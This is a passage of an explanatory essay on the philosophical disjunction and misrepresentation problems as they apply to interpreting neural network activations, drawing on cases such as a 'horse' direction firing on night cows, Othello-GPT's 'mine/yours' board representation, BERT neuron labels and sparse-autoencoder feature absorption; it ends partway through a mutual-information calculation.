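# Misrepresentation and the disjunction problem for neural network activations

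## Why a state that means whatever causes it can never be wrong

The disjunction problem, which comes from the philosophy of mind, is the problem of explaining how a physical state can be mistaken. Many philosophers have wanted to explain what a thought is about by what causes it, so that a thought is about dogs because dogs cause it. But a fox in bad light can cause the same thought. If causes settle what the thought is about, then it seems to be about dogs or foxes in bad light, and the person who took the fox for a dog made no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the modern form of these theories to Dennis Stampe in 1977 and Fred Dretske in 1981. Jerry Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984) gave the problem its best-known form. It now arises in research on artificial neural networks, where people try to work out what part of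 a network represents by finding what activates it.

Wentworth and Petersen's *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue between an AI alignment researcher and a philosopher, describes a network that removes noise from photographs. One quantity inside the network goes up when the photograph shows a horse, and researchers have labelled that quantity "horse". When the network is given a picture of a cow at night, the quantity also goes up, and the network cleans the picture as though it showed a horse. The dialogue adapts this example from an older story about somebody glancing out of a window. Most people would say that the network was wrong about the cow, but it is surprisingly hard to say what makes that true.

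An *activation* is the number, or list of numbers (a vector), that part of a network takes while processing an input. Researchers often measure a vector along a chosen direction, which gives a single number. A *firing* occurs when an activation, or its value along such a direction, rises above a stated threshold. Researchers may look for a direction for horses by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property from the network's activations. They test what the direction does with an *intervention*, which means changing an input, an activation, a weight (one of the numbers that training adjusts) or the training set and observing what else changes.

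Philosophers call the physical or numerical state that does the representing the *vehicle*. Here it is the activation along the horse direction. The *content* is what the vehicle represents, and so what would have to be true for it to be correct. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that people in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained networks from their internal workings, tend to use "feature" for both. They might use it for a neuron or a direction, or for the thing represented, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. *Misrepresentation* occurs when a vehicle's content is false of the present input. Nobody disputes that the horse direction fired for the night cow, but whether the network misrepresented the cow depends on what the content was.

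### The crude causal theory

On the simplest account of content, a state means whatever reliably causes it. Fodor called this the *crude causal theory*, and researchers come close to assuming it when they name a direction after the pictures that activate it. Robert Cummins, in *Covariance II*, splits the theory into two claims. The first is that each occurrence of a symbol stands for the thing that caused it. The second is that the symbol as a type means the property whose instances reliably cause it.

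The theory has attractions. Fodor wanted to explain representation without using words like "means" or "about", since an explanation that used them would be circular. He knew of only two candidates, resemblance and causation, and he thought resemblance hopeless. An example of Stampe's shows why. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she played the right causal part in producing it.

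Applied to the horse direction, however, the theory leads somewhere odd.

1. Horses reliably make the direction fire.
2. So, by the crude causal theory, a firing has the content "horse".
3. Cows at night also reliably make the direction fire.
4. A cow at night is not a horse. If the content were simply "horse", a firing on the cow would be a misrepresentation.
5. But the theory counts every reliable cause towards the content, and step 3 has supplied a new one. The content is therefore "horse or cow at night".
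6. The animal in the picture is a horse or a cow at night. The firing is correct.
7. Steps 3 to 6 go through for anything else that sets the direction off. So no firing ever misrepresents anything.

The content in step 5 is a *disjunctive content*, "A or B", which covers both the expected and the unexpected causes of a firing. The *disjunction problem* is to explain why a state that both As and Bs cause means A, and is wrong about Bs, instead of meaning "A or B". Boghossian makes the same argument in *Naturalizing Content* with a "deceptively horsey looking cow". What looked like a false use of a symbol for horses becomes a correct use of a symbol for cows or horses. Cummins summarizes the problem by writing that misrepresentation is "always upstaged by a redescription of the alleged content".

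Fodor added a reason to think that the theory favours the wider content. Suppose the direction fires on 1,000 pictures, of which 960 show horses and 40 show cows at night. "Horse" is true of 96 percent of these pictures, and "horse or cow at night" is true of all of them. In general, Pr(A or B | firing) is at least Pr(A | firing). So anyone who assigns a state the property that its firings best indicate will tend to choose longer and longer disjunctions, each of which counts some former errors as correct.

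Cummins argues that counting only reliable causes would not exclude the cow, even if it was a fluke, because one can always make a cause reliable by describing it in more detail, for example as "this cow, at this distance, in this light". His argument applies directly to a network with fixed weights and no built-in randomness, since the same picture produces the same activation every time. Some mistakes are also systematic. If a person regularly takes shrews for mice, shrews reliably cause that person's mouse-thoughts, and the crude causal theory cannot describe this as a mistake.

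The problem remains even if the network has never processed a picture of a cow at night before, because causal claims cover what would happen as well as what has happened. In *The Problem of Misrepresentation Meets Connectionist Representations*, Mason Cash imagines a woman, Diedre, who learns to recognise kangaroos but has never seen a wallaby. If a wallaby would activate her kangaroo representation, then wallabies are already part of its content. For a network, the content would include every picture that would activate the direction, even pictures nobody has taken.

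Cash thinks "disjunctive" is a bad name for such contents. Suppose Diedre learned about kangaroos with only walruses for contrast. She may have learned something like "beast that gets around by hopping on its back legs", which is true of wallabies and is not an arbitrary list. He also blames the label, because calling the state "kangaroo" suggests in advance that it ought to mean kangaroos. "Representation #7934" would have been less leading. Both points apply to networks, where a researcher usually picks the label after looking at a limited set of examples. A descriptive content seems much more plausible than "horse or cow at night", but it allows for error only if something other than the causes fixes the description. Otherwise the description has to broaden to cover the next odd cause as well.

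Philosophers have proposed several repairs. *Teleosemantics* derives a state's content from the function of that state or of the system using it. Fodor's later proposal, *asymmetric dependence*, requires that cows cause the state only because horses do, and not the other way round. A repair must still allow some states to have disjunctive contents. In a 1987 passage quoted in Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality*, Fodor said that a causal theory should allow for two kinds of state that As and Bs both cause: one whose content is "A or B", and one whose content is A and which is sometimes false.

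### Why the possibility of error matters

Fodor was partly inclined to accept this result. In 1984 he suggested that false belief is in a certain sense impossible, and that this might be easier to accept than it seems. Most writers on the subject treat the result as a reason to reject the theory. Roche and Sober sensibly allow that a theory may occasionally imply that some type of belief is never false, but they say that a theory on which no belief could be false "has gone too far".

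The requirement that a representation can be wrong rests on a distinction between two senses of "means". Smoke means fire, and Colleen's spots mean that she has measles. Philosophers call this natural meaning, and it cannot be false, because if Colleen does not have measles then her spots never meant that she did. The sentence "Colleen has measles" can be false, because it means the same thing whether or not she is ill. Thoughts are like the sentence, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes it as common ground that their content cannot be natural meaning. Its entry *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, which refers especially to Paul Grice's 1957 work, describes a capacity for misrepresentation as "often regarded as essential for genuine representation".

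Under the crude causal theory, the horse direction only accompanies certain inputs, as smoke accompanies fire. Calling it a representation would then add nothing to a list of the inputs that make it fire. But if the direction can misrepresent a cow as a horse, calling it a representation adds a standard that each firing meets or fails to meet.

Misrepresenting a property is different from not representing it at all. A network that has only ever processed bank statements has no state for horses, so it doesn't misrepresent a horse when given a picture of one. Fodor illustrates the distinction with tree rings, which stand for years of growth. If wood-boring insects leave marks that look just like rings, one could say either that the marks misrepresent the tree's age or that they are not rings and so misrepresent nothing. On the second reading, they are like an English sentence that the wind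 happens to trace in the sand, which doesn't assert anything false. A similar doubt arises when a researcher pushes the activation along the horse direction over its threshold by hand, with no animal in the picture. The activation could be a false "horse", or it could be a number the researcher set that represents nothing.

It is easy to confuse misrepresenting something with not representing it at all. A reader who commented on Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue argued that every representation mixes correct and mistaken elements. The reader's examples were a child who recognises a horse without knowing that horses consist of atoms, and a man who recognises a campfire and believes that it is releasing phlogiston. Only the man is mistaken, since the child has no view about atoms.

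Boghossian notes that the crude causal theory also assigns the wrong meaning when nobody has made a mistake. Thinking that platypuses are not mammals might lead someone to think that cows are. Because a thought about platypuses caused a thought about cows, the theory implies that the symbol for cows means "cow or platypus-thought". Similar cases are common in language models, so unexpected activations and errors only partly overlap. For example, a question about saddles may well increase activation along a horse direction even though the text mentions no horse. It would be strange to count that either as a false detection or as proof that the direction means "horse or saddle question".

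### The horse, the light and the pixels

The rival contents so far have been "horse" and "horse or cow at night", but other causes of the activation are rivals too. The horse causes the activation through the light it reflected, the image on the camera's sensor and the pixel values the network received, and each of these also causes the activation. The *distality problem* is to explain why the state means the horse and not a cause closer to the activation, or one further back than the horse.

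Roche and Sober separate the two problems with a diagram in which *B* is the occurrence of the state, *X* is its intended content, *C*<sub>p</sub> is a nearer cause and *C*<sub>d</sub> is a more distant one. The distality problem is to explain why the content is *X* and not one of its neighbours in the causal chain *C*<sub>d</sub> → *X* → *C*<sub>p</sub> → *B*. The disjunction problem involves a logical arrow, from *X* to "*X* or *Y*". If there is a horse in the field, it follows that there is a horse or a cow in the field at that same moment, without any causal process linking the two.

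A remedy for one problem can fail to solve the other. Suppose only firings in good light count towards the content. Cows then no longer activate the direction, so the disjunction seems to go away. But pixel patterns remain candidates for the content, because even in good light a horse affects the network only through pixels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about dogs and the images they cast on the retina.

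The two problems are easiest to confuse where they interact. If the state's content is "pixels of a horse-looking kind", then the firing is correct, because the night cow produced pixels of that kind. The error has vanished again, this time without a disjunction. Another of Wentworth and Petersen's readers took this view, arguing that the network had correctly registered something that looks like a horse at night, and that the researchers were at fault for allowing only real objects as labels. Some early parts of an image network probably do represent only patterns in the image. But if we read every state this way, error becomes impossible, and no state in the network is about anything outside the image.

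### The problem reaches interpretability

Wentworth and Petersen wrote their dialogue because they thought most interpretability research had overlooked the problem. Philosophers trying to derive content from physical facts began with correlation and causation, found that these did not allow for error, and had to look for something more. In Wentworth and Petersen's account, most interpretability researchers still rely on correlation and causation. For example, they look for a vector that is active if and only if horses are involved.

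Suppose such a network does contain a vector whose content is "horse", but the vector is sometimes wrong, firing on some cows at night and failing to fire on some horses. A researcher who demands a perfect match will pass over it. One who finds it anyway will probably call it *polysemantic*, the field's word for a unit that responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth argues that the vector would seem to have several meanings when it actually has one and is sometimes wrong. If he is right, searching for ever cleaner correlations could lead researchers away from the vector they were looking for.

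Petersen adds that it is unclear whose standard decides whether a network is wrong. When an image classifier labels a raccoon as a cat, people call it an error because they wanted a cat detector. When a language model produces the sentence "the earth is flat", readers judge it false as they would if they read it in Wikipedia. But the philosophers needed states that are wrong by their own standard, with no outside interpreter, and by that standard a model trained to predict the next word may be doing well when it continues a flat-earther's text. Petersen and Wentworth suggest looking at what training optimised a vector to do, which is a teleosemantic answer, though Wentworth says he is not sure it is the right one.

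One objection from their readers was that a network need not contain any horse detector. It could recognise objects perfectly with parts that each respond to "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", if it had enough of them in the right arrangement, because training rewards the output of the whole network, not the tidiness of its parts. The objection is serious because disjunctive content is sometimes the right answer for a network, whereas in the philosophers' examples it is plainly wrong and the puzzle is how to exclude it.

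Whether a "horse" direction's firing for a cow counts as a mistake matters because researchers use the label to predict what will happen on inputs they have not tried. "Horse" and "horse or cow at night" lead to different predictions about which inputs the direction is good for. Another reader thought the question idle, because interpretability is about what a network does, and the label makes no difference to that if the cow produces the same behaviour as a horse. That would be a good reply if researchers had a complete list of what makes a direction fire and of everything that follows, but they have only a sample and a label.

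Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024, which says that models' representations converge as the models grow because they approximate one underlying reality. On this view, separately trained models that arrive at the same internal organisation may all have found the real categories. Landau and Keren (2026) reply in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that the evidence cannot support that conclusion, mainly because of the disjunction problem.

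The evidence is *kernel alignment*. For a network *f*, the kernel *K*<sub>f</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *x*<sub>j</sub>) gives the similarity between the activations that two inputs produce. Two networks align when their kernels give similar values for the same pairs of inputs. If two networks both place pictures of cows at night among the horses, their kernels agree perfectly on those pictures. This is true whether both networks represent "horse" and make the same mistake, or both represent "horse or cow at night" and make none, because the measure compares only activations and uses no information about which inputs count as errors.

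Landau and Keren also cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, who showed that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlation. When Gröger's team corrected for this, many of the reported alignment effects disappeared, but more modest, local forms of agreement survived. Landau and Keren take the result as a sign that the philosophical worry has practical consequences, but the connection is looser than they suggest. Accidental correlation is a statistical problem that a better measure can reduce, but even a flawless measure of alignment would not settle whether an activation means "horse" or "horse or cow at night". Landau and Keren recommend studying what the *downstream system*, the later part of the network that takes the activation as its input, does with it.

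A researcher who finds the horse direction firing on a cow at night has to decide between two readings. The first is that the direction means "horse" and the network has made an error. The label can then stay, and the concern is how the false "horse" will affect the rest of the network. The second is that the direction has accurately tracked a wider property, perhaps "horse or cow at night" or something better described as "large four-legged animal in outline". In that case there is no error, and the label needs changing. The record of firings is the same under both readings. It may not even be clear that the cow caused the firing, since the picture also contained a dark sky, a lot of camera noise and possibly a fence.

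## Finding out what makes the activation fire

The simplest way to check whether the cow caused the firing is to change one thing in the picture at a time. A researcher can paint out the fence, clean up the noise or show the same cow in daylight, and see which change stops the firing.

That identifies the cause in one picture. Finding out what the direction fires for in general requires measuring its precision and recall on a large, varied collection of pictures. *Precision* is the share of firings that occur on pictures of the supposed object, here horses. *Recall* is the share of horse pictures on which the direction fires. The invented figures below continue the earlier example, in which the direction fired on 960 pictures of horses and 40 of cows at night.

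| Pictures of | Number in the collection | Firings | Share that fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | 1,200 | 960 | 80% |
| Cows at night | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Cows by day | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| Empty fields at night | 300 | 0 | 0% |

The direction fires on night cows exactly as often as on horses. Precision is 96 percent only because the collection has so few night cows, and with equal numbers of the two it would drop to 50 percent. The bottom rows show that neither a cow nor darkness is enough by itself to make the direction fire. The top row shows that it did not fire on 240 horses, which nobody would find by looking only at the pictures that made it fire.

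Many researchers look only at those pictures, and only at the strongest of them. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, make this complaint about research on sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding directions. They add that the more rigorous studies have mostly measured precision, and that few have looked at recall. The strongest examples can also make an activation's content look narrower than it is. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes directions in small language models that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, although their top examples suggested something more specific. It is safer to divide the range of activation values into bands, starting just below the threshold, and look at the same number of examples from each.

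In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied neurons that seemed to detect curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. When they had a computer adjust an image to make one of these neurons fire as strongly as possible, curves appeared. Photographs that activated the neuron strongly contained curves at the expected angle, and those that activated it moderately contained rougher curves or curves at a slightly different angle. As they rotated a picture, the neuron's activation gradually fell and the neuron for the next angle began to fire. They also examined the weights leading into the neurons, checked which later neurons used them, and set weights by hand to build a curve detector that behaved much like the original. They still allowed that some other, rare stimulus might activate the neurons.

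### A neuron for cats and cars

The same network contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether it was detecting something these share, such as a pair of round shiny things side by side, by generating images to activate it. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". The neuron is therefore a good candidate for having content that really is disjunctive. If it means "cat face or cat leg or car front", its firing for a car is not an error.

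However, an activation that fires for more than one kind of thing doesn't always have disjunctive content. InceptionV1 has some neurons that detect left-facing dog heads and others that detect right-facing ones, and later neurons respond to both. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases". The later neurons combine two detectors, but most people would say they simply detect dog heads.

Olah and colleagues found a clue to why a network would mix cats with cars. One neuron detected only cars, by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer had no such neuron and instead spread the information about cars over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues call this *superposition*, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern across several neurons.

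In an invented network with four neurons and six features, each feature raises a different pair of neurons from 0 to 1. A cat raises neurons 1 and 2, a car raises 1 and 3, and a dog raises 2 and 3. Neuron 1 responds to cats, cars and one other feature, but a later layer can pick out cats by adding neurons 1 and 2. The total is 2 for a cat and 1 for a car or a dog, so a threshold of 1.5 separates them.

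The 1 that a car contributes to the cat total is *interference*. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes interference as a drawback of storing so many features in a model. It is one reason to be careful with weak activations, since with a threshold of 0.5, the cat direction would count as firing for every car and every dog. If a picture shows a dog next to a car, neurons 1 and 2 both go up, the total is 2, and the cat direction fires with no cat present. Superposition works well only when such combinations are rare.

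Whether the network is wrong may therefore depend on which representational vehicle the researcher picked. Neuron 1 plausibly has a disjunctive content and is right about the car, while the sum of neurons 1 and 2 plausibly means "cat" and is wrong about the dog next to the car. Both can be true of the same network at once, so it makes little sense to ask what a neuron means before checking whether the network stores its features in single neurons.

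A list of causes that looks arbitrary may also have a common element that is not in the pictures. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) describes features extracted from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. One feature covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. These don't look alike, but English speakers use "pool" for both swimming pools and the billiards game, and the captions had linked them. "Thing that people caption with 'pool'" is a single content, and we can use it to predict something we couldn't predict from the list, that the feature will also respond to a motor pool. Another feature grouped angels with birds, probably because of the wings and feathers. A researcher who had labelled it "bird" would have to decide whether the angels were errors.

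### One neuron, three labels

Unlike the cat and car neuron, some neurons in BERT, a language model from Google, appear to respond to different things when tested on different collections of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* by running 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and reading the ten sentences in each collection that activated a neuron most.

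The top sentences for neuron 221 differed by dataset. Those from Quora were questions about what various songs meant. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date. Those from novels described somebody taking an object out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Any one of these lists would have led to a confident label. A control experiment suggests that it would be a mistake to combine all three in a long disjunction.

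Bolukbasi and colleagues asked annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether the sentences were top examples or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern for 80 percent of the neurons, but for only 14 percent of the random sets. They also both found a pattern for 82 percent of directions picked at random, so the result for neurons doesn't show that neurons are more meaningful than arbitrary directions. Across the four collections, annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

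They explain this by the way BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of activation space, and sentences that are close together in that space tend to be alike. So the sentences furthest along any direction will often be close together and have something in common, whether or not the direction means anything. The annotators probably also imagined some of the patterns, since one of them found 1.6 patterns per direction and another found 0.56.

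The three labels for neuron 221 describe the limits of three datasets, and nobody had shown that the neuron meant any of them. I would therefore not describe it as wrong about briefcases, or as right about a wider property that includes them. Some BERT neurons do follow the same thing across datasets, though much less often than results from one dataset would suggest. Within a single dataset, for between 23 and 30 percent of the pairings of a neuron with a word, the word became steadily more or less common as the activation rose. About 1.6 percent of pairings showed this pattern in the same direction in all four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets, which takes little effort and would have exposed the problem with neuron 221 straight away.

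The choice of data matters even more when researchers use it to build the direction. Some recent studies try to detect whether a language model registers that somebody is testing it. They average the activations over prompts that announce an evaluation and over prompts that read like ordinary use, then take the difference between the two averages as the "evaluation" direction. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six wordings of each kind of prompt and combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the tasks in the prompts the same.

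Noël compared the resulting directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The cosine was 0.9995 for directions built from the same pair of wordings on different tasks, and 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees, for directions built from different pairs. In four models of the Qwen2.5 family, the correlation between model size and how well the direction separated test prompts from ordinary ones was +0.94 with one pair of wordings and −0.82 with another. A researcher could therefore have reported that larger models are more sensitive to testing, or less sensitive, depending on which wordings they used. The choice of model accounted for only 0.8 percent of the variance in the scores.

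A direction like this may fire on an ordinary prompt because the prompt resembles the researcher's wording. Calling that a false "evaluation" would attribute to the model an error that comes from how the researcher built the probe. According to Noël's analysis, using more wordings helps, but testing more tasks hardly does. About 27 percent of the variation in the directions was common to all the wordings, and that common part seems a much better candidate for a state that means "evaluation". Noël says the result concerns the method and leaves open whether models represent being evaluated.

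### Black and white, or mine and yours

In the next case, researchers had the right data and the right network but described its activations in the wrong terms. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs that it encloses. Othello-GPT received only lists of moves, without the rules or any information that there was a board, and learned to predict legal next moves with an error rate of 0.01 percent.

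Li and colleagues trained probes to read from Othello-GPT's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, was wrong more than 20 percent of the time at every layer. A probe with an additional layer, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, had an error rate as low as 1.7 percent. They concluded that Othello-GPT represented the board nonlinearly.

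In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained model but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. A linear probe for the new labels reached 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for the best linear probe for black and white. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same accuracies for the new labels.

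For any one square, the "mine" direction behaves like this:

| Player's turn | Disc on the square | "Mine" direction |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Fires |
| Black | White | Silent |
| White | White | Fires |
| White | Black | Silent |

If a researcher had looked only at positions on black's turn, the label "black" would have had perfect precision and recall. On white's turns, the direction would fire for every white disc and no black ones. The researcher could count all of these cases as errors, or could widen the content to "black disc on black's turn or white disc on white's turn", which sounds as contrived as "horse or cow at night". The label "mine" covers exactly the same firings without an "or".

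The table also shows why the linear probes for colour failed. A probe has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is to get the colour from what the network stores, and neither fact determines the colour alone. A weighted sum cannot combine them in this way, but the more flexible probe could, so it recovered a property that the network did not store in that form.

But someone who grew up with "mine" and "yours" would have to define "black" as "mine on black's turn or yours on white's turn". Whether a content is disjunctive depends on the vocabulary one starts with, so one can't tell whether an English label is right by counting its "or"s. Nanda and colleagues had better evidence for "mine" and "yours". Besides the linear probe, they found components of Othello-GPT that collect information only from the current player's moves, or only from the opponent's. They add that, in hindsight,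 "mine" and "yours" make perfect sense for a game whose rules are the same for both sides, and they warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

An accurate probe still might not be reading anything that the network uses. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that a powerful probe could recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the board from it. Li and colleagues had already tested for this. They edited the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and then had Othello-GPT predict the next move. If the model used the stored board, its predictions should be legal on the edited board, even when they were illegal on the real one.

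After the edit, the model's predictions mostly matched the legal moves on the edited board. Li and colleagues counted both illegal moves that the model predicted and legal ones that it left out, and found an average of 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game could reach, the average was 0.06, against 2.59. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding the "mine" or "yours" vector for a square to the activations, with an average of 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the edit. Adding the "empty" vector to erase a disc reduced the average to 0.02, from 2.73.

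These edits are strong evidence that Othello-GPT uses its record of the board, but weaker evidence about whether it records discs as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". Within a single position, turning a white disc black is the same edit as turning one of your discs into one of mine, so both teams could succeed. The evidence for "mine" is that Nanda and colleagues needed only one simple vector per square, whichever player's turn it was.

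Even the better label has limits, which a test on only the first twenty moves would miss. The probes become less accurate towards the end of the game, and in many late positions the network computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it uses simpler rules when few squares are empty. There may also be a better vocabulary for describing the board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats the square and the owner of the disc as separate concepts and shows that one can capture the board by combining them, so "my disc on E6" would be a compound of two contents.

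*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025), by three members of the original team, tries to define when a state like this counts as a model of the world. Researchers must decide beforehand which probes and which descriptions of the world are simple enough, and no equally simple probe may be able to extract the same information from the raw input. These rules would stop a researcher from inventing a description afterwards to fit whatever fired. They would not settle whether the state represents "black" or "mine", since both descriptions are simple, unless the researcher had also agreed to use only linear probes.

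### A word that the feature misses

Probes need labels, and the labels can be wrong. Single neurons need none, but superposition makes them hard to read. Many researchers therefore use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that they train to break the first network's activations into simpler parts. It turns an activation *a* into a long list of numbers *f*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds *a* from the list:

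*f* = σ(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*a* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

*â* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*f* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

Here σ is a function that sets negative values to zero, and the *W*s and *b*s are numbers that training adjusts. Each entry in *f* is a *latent*. When a latent fires, it adds its own direction to the reconstruction *â*. Training rewards a close match between *â* and *a* and penalises firing. Researchers hope that each latent will come to represent one understandable thing.

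Chanin and colleagues tested this hope with spelling, where the right answer is always known. In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, they found a latent that fired for nearly all the words beginning with S in their example, but not for "short". A different latent, which responded to forms of the word "short", fired instead. They call this *feature absorption*, because the specific latent takes over some of the cases the general one would otherwise cover.

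When the S latent fails to fire on "short", it could be making an error, or it could mean "starts with S, except for 'short'". This reverses the disjunction problem raised by the night cow, where the content might be widened to include an unexpected firing. Here the content might be narrowed to exclude a word on which the latent unexpectedly does not fire, and any miss could be written in as an exception this way. It is also unclear whether a latent represents anything when it does not fire. Its inactivity could mean "does not start with S", which is false of "short", or it could leave the first letter unrepresented.

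The experiments make me doubt that either answer is about Gemma. The model can spell "short", and a linear probe on its activations correctly identifies the first letter as S. The "short" latent carries the missing information. The S component of its direction is only about a fifth as large as the S latent's, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly on this word as the S latent normally would, so it adds a similar amount of S. When Chanin and colleagues set the "short" latent to zero, the model's preference for S as the first letter fell sharply. When they first removed the S component from the latent, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect.

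So the activation in Gemma contained the S all along. The later layers take that activation as their input, not the researcher's latents. The gap was in how the autoencoder divided the activation up.

A toy experiment supports this diagnosis. Chanin and colleagues made artificial activations out of four features, so they knew which features were present in each activation, and trained an autoencoder with four latents on them. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder found all four. Then they changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, just as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, even though feature 0 was present too, and the latent for feature 1 represented both features.

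The penalty on firing explains why. Suppose both features are vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, each latent's direction also has length 1, and the penalty is proportional to the total activation of the latents. Using one latent for each feature gives a total activation of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent that points along the sum of the two features can rebuild the same activation by firing at √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so training favors the single latent because its penalty is lower. The general latent then has to not fire, or the reconstruction would contain too much of feature 0.

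Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the name absorption for a case that goes the other way, in which one general direction replaces the specific ones. Their example is a direction for fruit that takes the place of separate features for apples, bananas and pears. Suppose *k* specific features are present at once, each firing latent costs λ, and α measures how much of each specific feature the general direction leaves out. Separate latents cost *k*λ. One shared latent costs λ for firing and *k*α² for the poorer reconstruction. The shared latent is cheaper when λ is greater than

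λ<sub>c</sub> = α²*k*/(*k* − 1)

With *k* = 3 and α = 0.2, for instance, the switch comes at λ = 0.06. Zhang and colleagues tested 30 settings on synthetic data, and in all of them the switch came within 15 percent of the predicted value. The researcher chooses λ when training the autoencoder, and raising it from 0.05 to 0.07 could replace three latents for particular fruits with one for "apple or banana or pear" without changing the network under study.

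Newer autoencoders reduce the problem but don't remove it. Grandien and colleagues compared six types and found two forms of absorption: a hard form, in which the general latent doesn't fire, and a soft form, in which it fires more weakly as the specific latent fires more strongly. Some newer designs have less of the hard form but keep the soft one. The results were much the same on three quite different image networks, so they attributed absorption to the way people train autoencoders, not to the activations themselves. The soft form can mislead anyone who uses a threshold to decide whether a latent is active, because a general latent can fall just below the threshold on the clearest examples.

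The network itself can still be wrong. If a linear probe also failed to find the S in "short", and the model misspelled the word, the error would more likely be in the network. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other people had trained, so absorption is worth checking for early. If the horse direction came from an autoencoder, some of the 240 horses it missed may be Shetland ponies that activate a separate latent.

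## Comparing candidate contents by probability

A researcher who has counted what makes the direction fire can score "horse" and "horse or cow at night" against that record. Which content scores higher depends on the scoring method, so the scores alone don't settle what the direction represents.

Suppose a new collection has 1,000 images, of which 100 show horses, 10 show cows at night and 890 show neither. The direction fires on 101 images, 95 of horses and 6 of cows at night. Recall is Pr(firing | content), and precision is Pr(content | firing).

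A narrower content can never have higher precision than a broader one that includes it, which was Fodor's point about longer and longer disjunctions. In this example, precision is 95/101 = 0.94 for "horse" and 101/101 = 1 for "horse or night cow". It is also 1 for "picture", which is true of every input.

Recall has the opposite fault of favoring narrow contents. It is 95/100 = 0.95 for "horse" and 101/110 = 0.92 for the disjunction, so "horse" scores higher. But if the direction happened to fire on every grey horse, "grey horse" would score 1, which is higher still. The recall of a disjunction is also a weighted average of the recalls of its parts, so it can't be higher than both. If the neuron for cats and cars really has a disjunctive content, we could never identify that content by choosing the one with the highest recall.

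*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) illustrates both faults with an imaginary neuron that fires for all pets and nothing else, though it swaps the names "recall" and "precision". Pr(content | firing) is 1 for both "pet" and "animal", while Pr(firing | content) is 1 for "pet", "dog" and "cat". The paper recommends *intersection over union*, which is the number of images where the neuron fires and the content is true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. Only "pet" scores 1 on this measure. But the pet neuron never makes a mistake, so the example doesn't show how the measure performs when a neuron does.

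### When a mistake becomes part of the content

*Mutual information* also penalises contents that are too wide or too narrow. It measures how much one's uncertainty about whether the direction fires goes down, on average, on learning whether the content is true of the image. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If the direction fires with probability *p*, the uncertainty is

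*H*(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

For the 1,000 images, the calculation goes like this:

1. The direction fires on 101 of the 1,000 images, so the uncertainty at the start is *H*(0.101) = 0.472 bits.
2. For "horse", the uncertainty is *H*(95/100) = 0.286 among the 100 horses and *H*(6/900) = 0.058 among the other 900 images. The weighted average is 0.1 × 0.286 + 0.9 × 0.058 = 0.081.
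3. The mutual information with "horse" is 0.472 − 0.081 = 0.391 bits.
4. For "horse or night cow", the uncertainty is *H*(101/110) = 0.409 among the 110 images that fit and zero among the rest, where the direction never fires. The weighted average is 0.11 × 0.409 = 0.045.
5. The mutual information with the disjunction is 0.472 − 0.045 = 0.427 bits.

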